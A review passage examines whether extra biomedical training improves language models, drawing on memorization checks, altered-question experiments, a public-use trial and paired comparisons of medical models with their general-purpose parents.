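Here *d* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other, and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the largest possible *d* for texts of that length. A similarity of 0.95 or more counted as a near-exact match. If the second half of a question has 300 characters, the model may get at most 15 wrong.

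The method can detect text that GPT-4 has memorized. GPT-4 reproduced 17% of the items in SQuAD 2.0, a public set of reading-comprehension questions, with 99% overlap. On the official USMLE practice materials, the overlap never reached 50%. The researchers concluded that the official questions were probably not in the training data. They also said the materials are behind a paywall, but that is true only of the larger set, the Self-Assessment. They downloaded the Sample Exam from the USMLE's public website, where a web crawler could have found it. GPT-4's zero-shot scores on the two sets were nearly the same, though, so public availability doesn't seem to have helped it much.

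The researchers describe their check for memorization as having "high precision but unknown recall". A match is strong evidence of memorization, but the lack of one proves little, because a model could have learned the answer from a paraphrase, a student's flashcard or a forum thread and still be unable to recite the question.

In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) use a looser check that could catch some of these cases. They gave each model only the answer options and had it write the question. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, judged whether the result matched the original. They ran fourteen models in September 2026 and analyzed twelve of them in detail on 2,576 questions from MedQA and two other exam sets. The best models reconstructed about a quarter of the questions (26.8% for Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Plus and 25.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna), and the weakest reconstructed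 9.3%. Google's two specialized models, MedGemma 27B and 4B (27 and 4 billion parameters), were in the middle, at 17.9% and 15.5%, so there is no sign that they had been trained on more of the questions than the general-purpose models.

A model can reconstruct a question without having memorized it. If all four options are gout drugs, a model can guess much of the question from them, and a more capable model will guess better. But the experiment allows a rough estimate of how much familiarity could matter. On average, models scored 7.4 points higher on the multiple-choice questions they could reconstruct than on the rest. If a model reconstructs 26.8% of the questions and has that average gap, its overall score is about 0.268 × 7.4 ≈ 2 points above its score on the questions it could not reconstruct. Some of those two points must arise because easy questions are easier both to answer and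 to reconstruct. Memorization of this kind therefore explains little of a score above 90%, though the experiment could still miss knowledge picked up from near-copies.

Checks like these can also give false alarms. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams*, Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues (2026) ran a published contamination test on six models, using the 2015, 2020 and 2026 editions of Poland's final exams for doctors and dentists. For Meta's Llama 3.3, the test gave a contamination level of 17.5–18% for 2015 and 13.5–18% for 2026. Meta released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, so its training data can't have included the 2026 exams, and the test must give readings in this range even without contamination. Lasik and colleagues reasonably take the similar readings across years as a sign that contamination was limited.

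### Questions newer than the models

A more direct approach is to test models on questions that appeared after their training data ended. The internal medicine study in the previous section did this in 2023, and GPT-4 passed comfortably. In *Performance of large language models on the radiation and cancer biology practice exam*, Bertschmann, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested models on 335 questions from a 2023 study guide for radiation oncologists. They collected the answers between August and December 2023 and report that the models' training data ended in September 2021. GPT-4 got 81% right, GPT-3.5 62% and Llama 2 52%. GPT-4's score is close to its average of about 83% on licensing exams worldwide, which is hard to explain if its scores on the older exams depended mainly on memorized questions. However, the 2023 study guide may reuse questions from earlier editions.

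Newer models have also done worse on newer material, but the reason is less clear. *LiveClin* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) turned published case reports into exams that follow a patient from first visit to long-term care, with ten options per question. In a pilot study, GPT-5 solved 45% of the cases published before its training data ended and nearly 10 percentage points fewer of those published afterward. The researchers attribute the drop to contamination and outdated knowledge. Their cases come from PubMed Central, the free archive of biomedical articles, and general training collections such as the Pile include articles from it. If GPT-5 did better on the older cases because it had read the original reports, then what the researchers call contamination is also biomedical pretraining in sense 1, and the gap is a rough hint of how much reading the relevant article helps, though newer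 cases may differ in other ways.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller drops. It collected 2,756 cases from online communities where verified doctors answer questions, and scored each model's advice against a checklist drawn from the doctor's reply. Of 38 models, 84% did worse on cases posted after their training data ended, but the largest drop was only about 4 points. Giving the models retrieved medical documents recovered much of the loss, which suggests that they lacked recent knowledge rather than the advantage of having seen the cases. Biomedical material provided at the time of use (sense 4) can supply that knowledge. The best score was 39.2%, for GPT-5.2. It was this low partly because a model loses points when it leaves out advice that one particular doctor happened to give. Specialized models did not stand out. Baichuan M3, a Chinese medical model, scored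 25.6%, and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-OSS 120B scored 25.0%.

In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026), six leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote new board-style questions. All six then judged which questions were sound, and a question needed at least four votes to be kept. The researchers found no close matches for them in MedQA or other public sets. The same six models scored between 85.7% and 91.7% on the resulting 300-question exam. Physicians got 85.6% right on a subset of 90 questions, while a majority-style score for the models was 94.4%, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

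This is good evidence that high scores carry over to new questions, but the exam probably overstated the models' ability. If most of them share a mistaken belief, a question that exposes it would either fail the vote or enter the exam with the wrong answer marked as correct.

### What happens when researchers alter the questions

A model can also score well by recognizing the right answer among the options. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* by replacing the correct option in 100 MedQA questions with "None of the other answers". A clinician confirmed that the new option was right in 68 of them. In March and April 2025, six general-purpose models answered the original and altered versions of those 68 questions, with instructions to reason in writing first.

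| Model | Correct, original (of 68) | Correct, altered (of 68) | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 | 57 | 8.8 |
| OpenAI's o3-mini | 65 | 54 | 16.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60 | 42 | 26.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 63 | 40 | 33.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 55 | 29 | 38.2 |

The numbers come from the article's table, which its text contradicts for the three models in the middle. Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that reasons through a case should do equally well on both versions, because the medicine is the same. They interpret the drops as a sign of pattern matching.

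A less dramatic explanation for the drops is that the models have less knowledge than their original scores suggest. Suppose a model rates two options as plausible and the right one as slightly more likely. It gets full credit on the original question. The altered question removes the right option, and the model must then be confident enough to reject the other one. This is harder for anyone with partial knowledge, and the study has no human scores to show how much harder. If this explanation is right, more biomedical training could still help.

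The usual objection to this experiment is that the models are old. By late 2026 all six are several generations behind, and the two that did best, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, were the only ones trained to reason at length, as most leading models now are. A study by Lasik and colleagues serves as a partial retest. They altered questions from Polish medical exams, in Polish and English. In some questions, they replaced the right answer with "none of the answers is correct". In others, the model had to list every true statement instead of choosing among ready-made combinations. The best of their 21 models, the general-purpose Qwen3.5-122B, averaged 77.3% on the original questions and 47.0% on the altered ones.

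Part of that drop comes from the scoring. A model that judges each of four statements correctly 90% of the time gets the whole list right only about 66% of the time (0.9<sup>4</sup>), and Lasik and colleagues gave no partial credit. They also left out the flagship commercial models because of cost, and commercial models came close to a perfect score in OpenEvidence's test. The experiment shows that a 2026 model can still fall by 30 points, but not how GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5 would do.

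The "none of the answers" test can itself be misleading. MediPhi, a small medical model from Microsoft, was the only one of the 21 models to improve on the altered Polish questions, and the researchers traced the gain to its tendency to choose the "none" option.

The Polish tests also included seven medical models, and medical training did not consistently improve scores on the altered questions. MedGemma 27B, Google's Gemma 3 27B with additional medical training, did about as well as plain Gemma 3 on the original questions (60.8% against 60.0%) but worse on the altered ones (14.1% against 19.9%). Among 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBioLLM and Meditron3, two medical models built on earlier versions of Llama, scored about 10 points below Llama 3.3 on the original questions but 3 or 4 points above it on the altered ones.

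Small changes to the prompt can affect exam scores more than medical training does. Earlier researchers had tested models on the Polish exams with a prompt that included a sample answer, and some models tended to repeat it. When Lasik and colleagues removed the sample and restricted replies to valid answers, the average score of the medically trained Meditron3 on the unaltered exams rose from 16.8% to 55.8%, while Llama 3.3's barely changed. Comparing the two models with the old prompt would have made medical training look very harmful.

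Nananukul and Kejriwal went further and removed the answer options. Average accuracy on the three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%, and each of the twelve models lost at least about 24 points. GPT-5.6 Luna, the strongest without options, fell from about 90% to about 66%, so recent models still have the problem. But the researchers used every question, including those that make little sense without options. A question such as "Which of the following is a risk factor?" has many correct answers, and the judge accepted only those that agreed with the official one. An unknown share of the 31-point drop is therefore due to the questions.

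The two largest drops belonged to the specialized models, MedGemma 4B (40.0 points) and MedGemma 27B (37.6). Nananukul and Kejriwal suggest that models with medical training rely more on the answer options. The Gemma comparison in the Polish study points the same way, but there are other possible reasons:

- Smaller models generally lost more than larger ones from the same company, and both MedGemma models are small.
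- MedGemma 27B used only about 180 tokens per question without options, counting the question itself, while Llama 3.1 8B used about 390 and GPT-5.6 Luna about 490. It must have answered with almost no written reasoning.
- On MedBullets, the newest of the three question sets, MedGemma 4B's drop was close to the average.

The result covers only two specialized models, both from one family, so it is at most a reason to doubt that a specialized model's exam score means more than a general-purpose model's.

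Exam questions also present cases with the relevant findings already gathered. *LLMs Fall Short on Clinical Reasoning Tasks* describes a study that instead took 21 general-purpose models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Opus, through 29 standard cases stage by stage. HealthDay's *Large Language Models Perform Poorly for Differential Diagnosis* (2026) reports that the models were accurate on the final diagnosis but did worse at differential diagnosis, which means listing the conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms before the test results are in.

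### When members of the public use the models

Outside an exam, someone has to describe the problem to the model and then act on its answer. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this process, run between August and October 2024 with 1,298 adults in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in up to two of ten written scenarios, which ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid hemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They had to choose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they suspected.

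The researchers randomly gave participants GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a model that searches the web before it answers) or no model. People without a model used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted health websites. Three doctors agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others listed the relevant conditions. Naming any one condition on the list counted as correct.

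| | Model alone: names a relevant condition | Relevant condition comes up in the conversation | Model alone: right course of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People who used the models did far worse than the models alone. They named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right course of action about as often and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

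The three models named a relevant condition 95% of the time on average when tested alone. In conversation with a person, they mentioned one about 69% of the time, 26 points lower. The rate fell by at least another 34 points in people's final answers.

The first loss came largely from incomplete descriptions. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read, the opening message left out important information. The models were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid hemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people did barely better than if they had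 picked from the suggestions at random.

More biomedical training data would do little about most of this. The models already named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when they had the whole scenario, so better medical knowledge could add at most five percentage points there. Articles and textbooks would not teach a model to ask about a symptom that someone forgot to mention, or to say plainly which of its suggestions matters. Fine-tuning on real consultations, in which doctors draw out the key facts, might help, but the trial did not test this. Such consultations would count as biomedical data in sense 3. Medical training could improve the choice of a course of action more, since the models got that right only 56% of the time on their own.

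The problem did not show up in exam scores. Bean and colleagues gave the three models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of the people using it got the matching scenario right. These models are now two years old. The researchers expect newer or specialized models to do better on benchmarks, but they doubt that the gains will necessarily reach real users. A newer model that asks better follow-up questions could narrow the gap without any more medical knowledge.

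### What exam scores can support

Even if a model scored 100% on questions it had certainly never seen, the score would answer only part of the question about biomedical data. Let *T* be everything the model trained on, *B* the biomedical text within it, and *X* some extra biomedical data that a developer might add. Write *S* for the score that a model gets on one particular exam after a given training. Two different quantities go by the name of "need":

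$$\text{value of the biomedical text already in } T = S(T) - S(T \setminus B)$$

$$\text{value of extra biomedical data} = S(T + X) - S(T)$$

A perfect score means that *S*(*T*) is 1, so the second quantity can't be greater than zero and the extra data can't raise the score on that exam. The first quantity, which corresponds to sense 1, could still be anything from 0 to 1, and only training a model without *B* would show how large it is.

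The result also holds only for that exam. *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026) sorts medical uses of AI into five categories, including writing clinical notes and communicating with patients, and a licensing exam tests little of these two skills.

Scores near the maximum also don't show which model is better, because a question that two models both get right doesn't distinguish them. In Nananukul and Kejriwal's full collection of 3,076 questions, all twelve models answered the same 1,448 correctly and missed the same 107, so only about half of the questions showed any difference between them.

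The highest achievable score may also be below 100%. On all 1,273 MedQA questions, the four best models in that study, from three different companies, scored between 94.0% and 94.7%. Their scores may be so close because around one question in twenty has a faulty answer key or depends on a missing image, though the models may also share the same gaps in knowledge. PubMedQA scores have risen even less, from 81.2% for GPT-4 in 2023 to a best of 81.6% in September 2026. Disputed answers may be keeping scores on that test well below 100%.

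## Experiments that add biomedical training to the same model

The value of extra biomedical data is *S*(*T* + *X*) − *S*(*T*), a model's score with the data minus its score without it. Comparing GPT-4 with Med-PaLM 2 can't isolate that value because the models differ in too many other ways. The cleanest test gives a copy of a model extra biomedical training, then asks both versions the same questions. The two versions have the same number of parameters, architecture (the arrangement of layers that process the text) and earlier training. Their scores can still differ by chance or because a prompt happens to suit one version, and much of the work since 2024 has tried to rule out these explanations.

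Outsiders can run this test only on models whose parameters the developer has published, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and the models of the French company Mistral. Many pairs are available to compare, because a medical version usually follows soon after each stronger general-purpose model is released.

### Early gains with small models

Researchers first ran this comparison on BERT-type models. In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) continued pretraining Facebook's general-purpose model RoBERTa on more than seven billion tokens of biomedical papers. They then fine-tuned the original and adapted versions on the same labeled examples. The adapted version scored about two points higher at recognizing how a chemical acts on a protein, and less than half a point higher at sorting sentences from clinical-trial abstracts into categories such as background, methods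 and results. When they continued pretraining on text from an unrelated field instead, the chemical-protein score fell below the original's, so the gain came from the biomedical content and not just from more training.

Gu and colleagues trained PubMedBERT from scratch on biomedical text and tested it on thirteen biomedical datasets. It averaged about 81 points, compared with about 80 for BioBERT, which started from BERT and continued training on biomedical text, and about 76 for BERT itself. Biomedical training raised the average by four or five points for a model of this size, and starting from scratch added only about one point compared with continuing from BERT.

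BERT's training text contained little biomedical writing, but many later general-purpose models learned from collections such as the Pile that already include much of PubMed. For those models, some of the extra data *X* repeats text already in *T*, so BERT's gain would not necessarily carry over.

### Ten medical models and the models they came from

By 2023, developers were applying continued pretraining to models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and reporting better exam scores. Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) doubted those reports in *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. They examined how the developers of nine medical models had tested their work. Six had compared their model with the general-purpose model it was built from, and none had checked whether the difference could be due to chance.

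The study paired ten medical language models with the exact models they were built from, which were versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. It tested them on 13 sets of medical knowledge questions, including MedQA and PubMedQA, and 8 sets of tasks based on clinical notes, such as working out what an abbreviation stood for and deciding from a patient's record whether the patient had diabetes.

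The researchers chose a prompt separately for each model and dataset. They generated ten prompt formats at random, designed one by hand, and paired each of the 11 with ten groups of three worked examples. Of these 110 combinations, they kept the one that scored highest on up to 500 validation questions separate from the test. In the zero-shot condition, they chose only among the 11 formats.

They then measured the gap between the two models on the *n* test questions:

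$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{med}}(x_i)=y_i]-\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{gen}}(x_i)=y_i]\Big)$$

Each term is 1 if only the medical model got question *i* right, −1 if only its parent did, and 0 if they were both right or both wrong. To see how much Δ depended on which questions happened to be in the test, they drew *n* questions at random with repeats allowed, recalculated Δ, and did this 10,000 times. If the middle 95% of the results lay entirely above zero, they counted a win for the medical model. If it lay entirely below, they counted a loss, and anything else was a tie. The study gives the results as percentages, which correspond to these counts:

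| Test | Comparisons | Wins for the medical model | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical knowledge, zero-shot | 89 | 8 | 50 | 31 |
| Medical knowledge, three examples | 89 | 11 | 44 | 34 |
| Clinical notes, zero-shot | 75 | 21 | 27 | 27 |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 30 | 8 | 5 | 17 |
| Medical knowledge, after fine-tuning both | 26 | 14 | 12 | 0 |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning both | 75 | 5 | 68 | 2 |

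Without fine-tuning, the medical models lost more often than they won in every row. A few results will be flukes, since two equally good models would still produce a false win about 2.5% of the time, or about two in 89 comparisons.

Many of the losses had little to do with medical knowledge, though. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model rambled, repeated the list of options or refused. When they restricted replies to the option letters, the zero-shot knowledge tests had 15 wins, 61 ties and 13 losses. The extra training had left the models' medical knowledge about the same, but some models had become worse at answering in the requested format.

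Training on conversations, rather than on biomedical text, may explain some of the zero-shot wins on clinical notes. Med42-v1 and Clinical-Camel, two 70-billion-parameter models trained partly on conversations, had 13 of the 21 wins. Their parent was the raw version of Llama 2, which Meta had not yet tuned to follow instructions and which often can't answer a plain question properly. When given three worked examples, Clinical-Camel won none of its three comparisons and lost two. BioMistral, a Mistral model with further pretraining on PubMed articles, was the only model to come out ahead on medical knowledge both with and without examples. It had no losses, but its scores were still low.

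Jeong and colleagues also reran the comparison the way many developers had done it. They chose the best prompt for the medical model, gave the same prompt to its parent, and counted the higher score as a win. The medical models' wins on zero-shot knowledge questions rose from 8 of 89 to 66 of 89. Clinical-Camel, with three examples, went from no wins and four losses to six wins and no losses on its eleven datasets, even when they kept the statistical test. The prompts behind that reversal differed trivially. One wrote "Question" between asterisks and followed it with an equals sign, and the other put hash signs before the word and a colon after it. When a new medical model is reported to beat its base, the result may therefore depend on which prompt the base got.

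The medical models did have an advantage after the researchers fine-tuned both models in each pair on the same exam questions. They never lost a comparison on exam questions, and they scored 1.6 points higher on average. Biomedical pretraining seems to help a model learn slightly more from medical questions. The advantage was usually smaller for models built on Llama 3 than for those built on Llama 2, and it nearly vanished on clinical notes, where 68 of 75 comparisons were ties. The researchers used LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, and they note that fine-tuning every parameter might give different results.

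"Medical adaptation" here covers both senses 2 and 3 of "need". Meditron was trained mostly on articles and guidelines, while Med42 was trained on medical questions with answers. Those questions included MedQA, so the knowledge rows leave it out. The averages in the table mix the two kinds of training.

### Case reports that the models had probably not seen

Dorfner, Dada and colleagues (2024), in *Biomedical Large Languages Models Seem not to be Superior to Generalist Models*, expected the medical models to outperform the generalist ones. They chose 140 recent multiple-choice case challenges from the *Journal of the American Medical Association* (JAMA) and 347 from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) because the models' makers were unlikely to have trained on them. The medical model's score comes first in each table cell.

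| Medical model | General-purpose model | JAMA cases | NEJM cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBioLLM 70B | Llama 3 70B | 66.4% / 65.0% | 74.1% / 74.6% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | Llama 3 8B | 17.9% / 57.1% | 30.0% / 64.3% |
| Med42 70B | Llama 2 70B | 52.9% / 45.7% | 56.5% / 43.5% |
| Clinical-Camel 70B | Llama 2 70B | 49.3% / 45.7% | 38.9% / 43.5% |
| BioMistral 7B | Mistral 7B | 27.9% / 52.1% | 37.2% / 46.4% |
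| Meditron 7B | Llama 2 7B | 12.9% / 44.3% | 4.9% / 26.8% |

At 70 billion parameters, the results are close or favor the medical model. The small medical models scored very poorly, and some of their scores are too low to be a measure of medical knowledge. Random guessing among four or five options would score 20–25%, but Meditron scored 4.9%. The researchers had to rearrange the prompt before Meditron and two other models produced comprehensible output. Meditron3 had similar trouble on the Polish exams.

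Most pairs in the table also don't compare a medical model with the exact model it was built from. All the general-purpose models in the table are versions that their developers had tuned to follow instructions. According to the list of parent models that Jeong and colleagues compiled, Meditron 7B, OpenBioLLM 8B and the two medical models built on Llama 2 70B all started from versions without that tuning. BioMistral started from version 0.1 of Mistral 7B, but Dorfner and colleagues compared it with version 0.2. That may be why BioMistral looks worse than its base here and better in the other study. Only OpenBioLLM 70B is paired with the exact model it was built from, Llama 3 70B, and the two perform about the same. With 140 cases, each JAMA score is uncertain by about eight points either way, so a difference of 1.4 points doesn't show that either model is better.

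Dorfner and colleagues suggest that the medical models overfitted to exam questions and underwent catastrophic forgetting, in which training on new material degrades what a model learned earlier. Forgetting is plausible for OpenBioLLM 8B, which also scored worse than its raw parent on 7 of 13 knowledge tests in the other study and better on none.

### Continued pretraining on German medical text

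If general-purpose models have already trained on most of PubMed, extra biomedical text ought to help most where such text is scarce. Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) tested this with German in *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*. They argue that data protection rules push German hospitals toward small models they can run on their own machines, and that small models are weak on medical German.

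The researchers first had to find medical text in FineWeb2, a public collection of web pages. Its 428 million German documents were far too many to label with a large model, so they had Mistral's Mixtral model label about 260,000 as medical or not, trained a much smaller classifier on those labels, and ran it over the whole collection. The classifier picked out 7.3 million documents with 5.1 billion words. On a sample of 100 documents, Mixtral's labels agreed with those of three human annotators about nine times in ten, though it had labeled some pages on ground almonds and personality tests as medical.

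They continued the pretraining of three general-purpose models on this text for two passes, which took 64 hours on 64 GPUs for one of the smaller models. All three had already learned to follow instructions, and training them to predict web pages eroded that ability. To restore it, the researchers used model merging, which combines the parameters of two models with the same architecture into one without any further training. If *W*<sub>orig</sub> and *W*<sub>med</sub> are matching blocks of parameters from the original and the medical version, the merged block is

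$$W(t)=\frac{\sin((1-t)\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_{\text{orig}}+\frac{\sin(t\theta)}{\sin\theta}\,W_{\text{med}}$$

where θ is the angle between the two blocks, treated as long lists of numbers. At *t* = 0 the result is the original and at *t* = 1 it is the medical version. A simple average of two lists that point in different directions is shorter than either of them, and this formula moves along the arc between them instead. The researchers varied *t* from layer to layer. In the earliest layers, the parts that relate words to one another came entirely from the original model and the parts that process each word separately came from the medical one, and by the last layers it was the other way round.

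They tested each version on German translations of MedQA and of three medical subjects from MMLU, a general exam benchmark. The scores are averages over the four tests.

| Model | Original | After continued pretraining | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7% | 56.3% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1% | 64.9% | 65.3% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9% | 73.5% | 74.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, random German web text | 59.1% | 61.7% | 62.9% |

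Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba's model) gained 6.2 points, and the 24-billion-parameter model gained 3.0, about half as much. The larger model had fewer errors to fix, so the gap is smaller when measured as the share of errors removed, which was about 15% for the 7B model and 11% for the 24B model. Each average has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the 24B model's gain is suggestive at best.

The specialized 7B model still scored well below the unspecialized 24B model, at 65.3% against 71.9%. On the German MedQA, the scores were 54.2% and 68.8%. A hospital that can run the 24B model would do better to use it as is than to specialize the 7B model.

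The last row of the table is a control that few studies of this kind include. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on the same amount of unfiltered German web text, in which under 1% of the documents were medical. This raised the merged model's average by 3.9 points, compared with 6.2 points for the medical text. Much of the gain from medical text therefore came from practice in German, and perhaps from merging. On MedQA, the unfiltered text did as well as the medical text (54.4% against 54.2%).

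The remaining 2.3-point advantage for medical text comes entirely from anatomy, where the medically trained model got 88 of 135 questions right and the control got 75. Anatomy counts for a quarter of the average, so those 13 questions add 2.4 points, and the differences on the other three tests roughly cancel out. Doll and colleagues conclude that the filtered text had a significant impact. Their control makes that result look weak, though it covers only one of the three models.

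GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, also chose the better of two answers to questions from a translated medical set. The merged Qwen model beat its original about two times in three, and merging raised its share of wins against the plain 24B model from 9% to 31%. The merged 24B model lost to its original, despite its higher exam score.

A second OpenAI model, GPT-4.1, checked 216 answers from each model for faults. The specialized 7B models made things up less often and left out less, but they were more long-winded, which the researchers attributed to the wordy web pages. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of its 216 answers, up from 12 before the training. Qwen did not have this problem. The number of answers with typing errors fell from 118 to 41 for Qwen but rose from 85 to 125 for Mistral. Exam scores do not measure any of these faults. Mistral 7B gained nearly seven points on the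 benchmarks, even though its language mixing made it unsuitable for German doctors.

### Medical terms and trial reports

In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) tested how well Llama 3.1 8B and UltraMedical, a version of it that other researchers had fine-tuned on medical text, handle medical terms. In one task, the models had to choose the right definition of a term in a clinical note extract from five options. In the other, they had to judge whether a word in the note was jargon, meaning a term that a layperson would probably not understand. That judgment matters for tools that rewrite records for patients.

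The general-purpose model, Llama, did better than UltraMedical on both tasks. It chose the right definition 76.1% of the time against 74.1%, a difference small enough to be chance. On spotting jargon, it scored 58.8% against 53.1%, where guessing would get 50%. The two models disagreed on 565 of the 2,990 jargon questions. Llama was right on 368 of those and UltraMedical on 197. If the models were equally good, a split this uneven would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

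In 367 of its 368 mistakes, UltraMedical called an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", jargon. It was also more confident when it was wrong. Llama instead tended to miss everyday words that have a special clinical meaning.

To find out why, Keng and Sun split each model's answer into contributions from its internal parts. A language model's score for a possible answer is, in the end, a sum:

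$$\text{score}=\sum_j w_j\,(U\cdot C_j)$$

Here *C<sub>j</sub>* is the output of part *j*, *U* converts it into a score for each answer, and the weight *w<sub>j</sub>* is normally 1. The parts that carried most of the information about medical terms were largely the same in both models, so fine-tuning had strengthened a few existing parts that push toward the answer "jargon" rather than building new knowledge in new parts. When the researchers learned new weights for UltraMedical, the weight of one such part fell to zero and the score rose from 53.1% to 56.1%, closing about half the gap with Llama. The same procedure made Llama slightly worse.

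The researchers point out that they did not control how UltraMedical was trained, so its makers' particular recipe could be to blame rather than medical fine-tuning in general. They tried to train their own version but could not get one good enough to use. Because the study covers only one pair of 8-billion-parameter models, it is best read as an example of how fine-tuning can go wrong.

General-purpose models also did better at checking reports of clinical trials. Laï-king and Paroubek (2025), in *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models*, asked models whether trial abstracts included what the CONSORT reporting standard requires, such as who was eligible and how many people were in each group. BioMistral, Meditron and OpenBioLLM scored lower than their general-purpose counterparts. The best result, 85% accuracy, came from a general-purpose model with worked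 examples in the prompt. For one of the two groups of abstracts, always answering "no" would have been right 70% of the time. The task depends little on medical knowledge and mostly on careful reading and following instructions, abilities that medical training seems to put at risk.

Some headline comparisons are weaker than they sound. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models for Emergency Departments Decision Support*, report that nine small general-purpose models outperformed eight medical ones. But the medical group included a program for finding names in Chinese text and several models that only summarize or simplify text. The closest match was between Llama 3 8B, which scored 59.7% on MedQA, and a medical version of it, which scored 57.2%. Google's general-purpose Gemma 2 9B scored 28%, barely above guessing, so the test setup evidently didn't suit every model.

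### Cases where the training helped

MedGemma shows the clearest exam gain. Google reported that the 27-billion-parameter version scored 87.7% on MedQA, against 74.9% for plain Gemma 3 of the same size. At 4 billion parameters, the scores were 64.4% and 50.7%. These gains are far larger than the ones above, and they come from the developer of the base model, which is well placed to train it further.

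MedGemma's gains did not carry over to the Polish exams, where MedGemma 27B and plain Gemma 3 scored within a point of each other. The extra training may have taught MedGemma more about American exam questions, or about medicine as English describes it, than about medicine itself. Gemma 4 31B, a later general-purpose model from Google of about the same size, has since overtaken MedGemma. It scores 93.1% on MedQA without reasoning at length first. On the harder exam set MedXpertQA, it scores 53.9% to MedGemma's 25.7%.

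KMed-31B, from November 2026, is a more interesting success because the gain is not in exam scores. NAVER, a South Korean company, built it from Gemma 4 31B for hospitals that must run a model on their own hardware. Its main tests come from HealthBench, OpenAI's set of health conversations, in which a grading model marks each reply against criteria that physicians wrote. HealthBench Hard is a subset of 1,000 difficult conversations, and HealthBench Professional has 525 that physicians wrote while testing an assistant. NAVER trained one version of KMed to answer directly and another to reason first.

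| Test | Gemma 4, direct | KMed, direct | Gemma 4, reasoning | KMed, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench Hard | 23.0 | 41.9 | 23.8 | 51.5 |
| HealthBench Professional | 37.9 | 50.2 | 42.0 | 59.2 |
| MedQA | 93.1% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% |
| MedXpertQA | 53.9% | 56.3% | 58.6% | 58.6% |
| JAMA cases | 75.9% | 76.1% | 78.0% | 77.9% |
| Israeli specialist board exams | 75.5% | 78.0% | 79.5% | 79.8% |

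Keeping the exam scores level took some work, because training a model on conversations tends to make it worse at exams. In the ConRub-Med project, also from 2026, training Qwen3 32B on open-ended medical answers raised its HealthBench Hard score from 9.5 to 33.2 but lowered its MedXpertQA score from 22.4% to 17.6%. KMed's developers think the two kinds of task interfere because they need different feedback, since an exam question has one right answer and a patient's question doesn't.

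They therefore trained four copies of Gemma 4 as separate specialists. Three learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes several answers to a question and training makes the better ones more likely. One answered exam questions without options, one answered exam questions with options, and one made diagnoses from published case reports. For all three, an answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the official one and 0 if it didn't.

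The conversation specialist went through three stages:

1. Fine-tuning on 50,000 simulated requests from clinicians, each with a model answer.
2. Reinforcement learning on 10,000 simulated conversations, with a judge model that scored each reply against a list of criteria written in advance.
3. A short final round on 2,000 conversations, in which a model wrote new criteria for each one after comparing the specialist's current replies with replies from four other models.

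To combine the specialists, the developers started again from a fresh copy of Gemma 4, the student. The student writes a reply to a question, and the specialist for that kind of question goes over it token by token. The signal for a token *v*, given the text *s* before it, is

$$\Delta(v)=\log q_c(v\mid s)-\log q_0(v\mid s)$$

where *q<sub>c</sub>* is the probability that the specialist gives to the token and *q*<sub>0</sub> is the probability that raw Gemma 4 gave it, before Google tuned it to follow instructions. A large Δ means that later training made the specialist favor this token. The program compares Δ with its average over the tokens that the student might have written there. It then makes the student's choice more likely if it was above average and less likely if it was below, and skips tokens where a direct comparison of specialist and student points the other way. For comparison,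 the developers trained one model on all four tasks at once. Its average over the six tests was about the same, but three of the four exam scores dropped below Gemma 4's.

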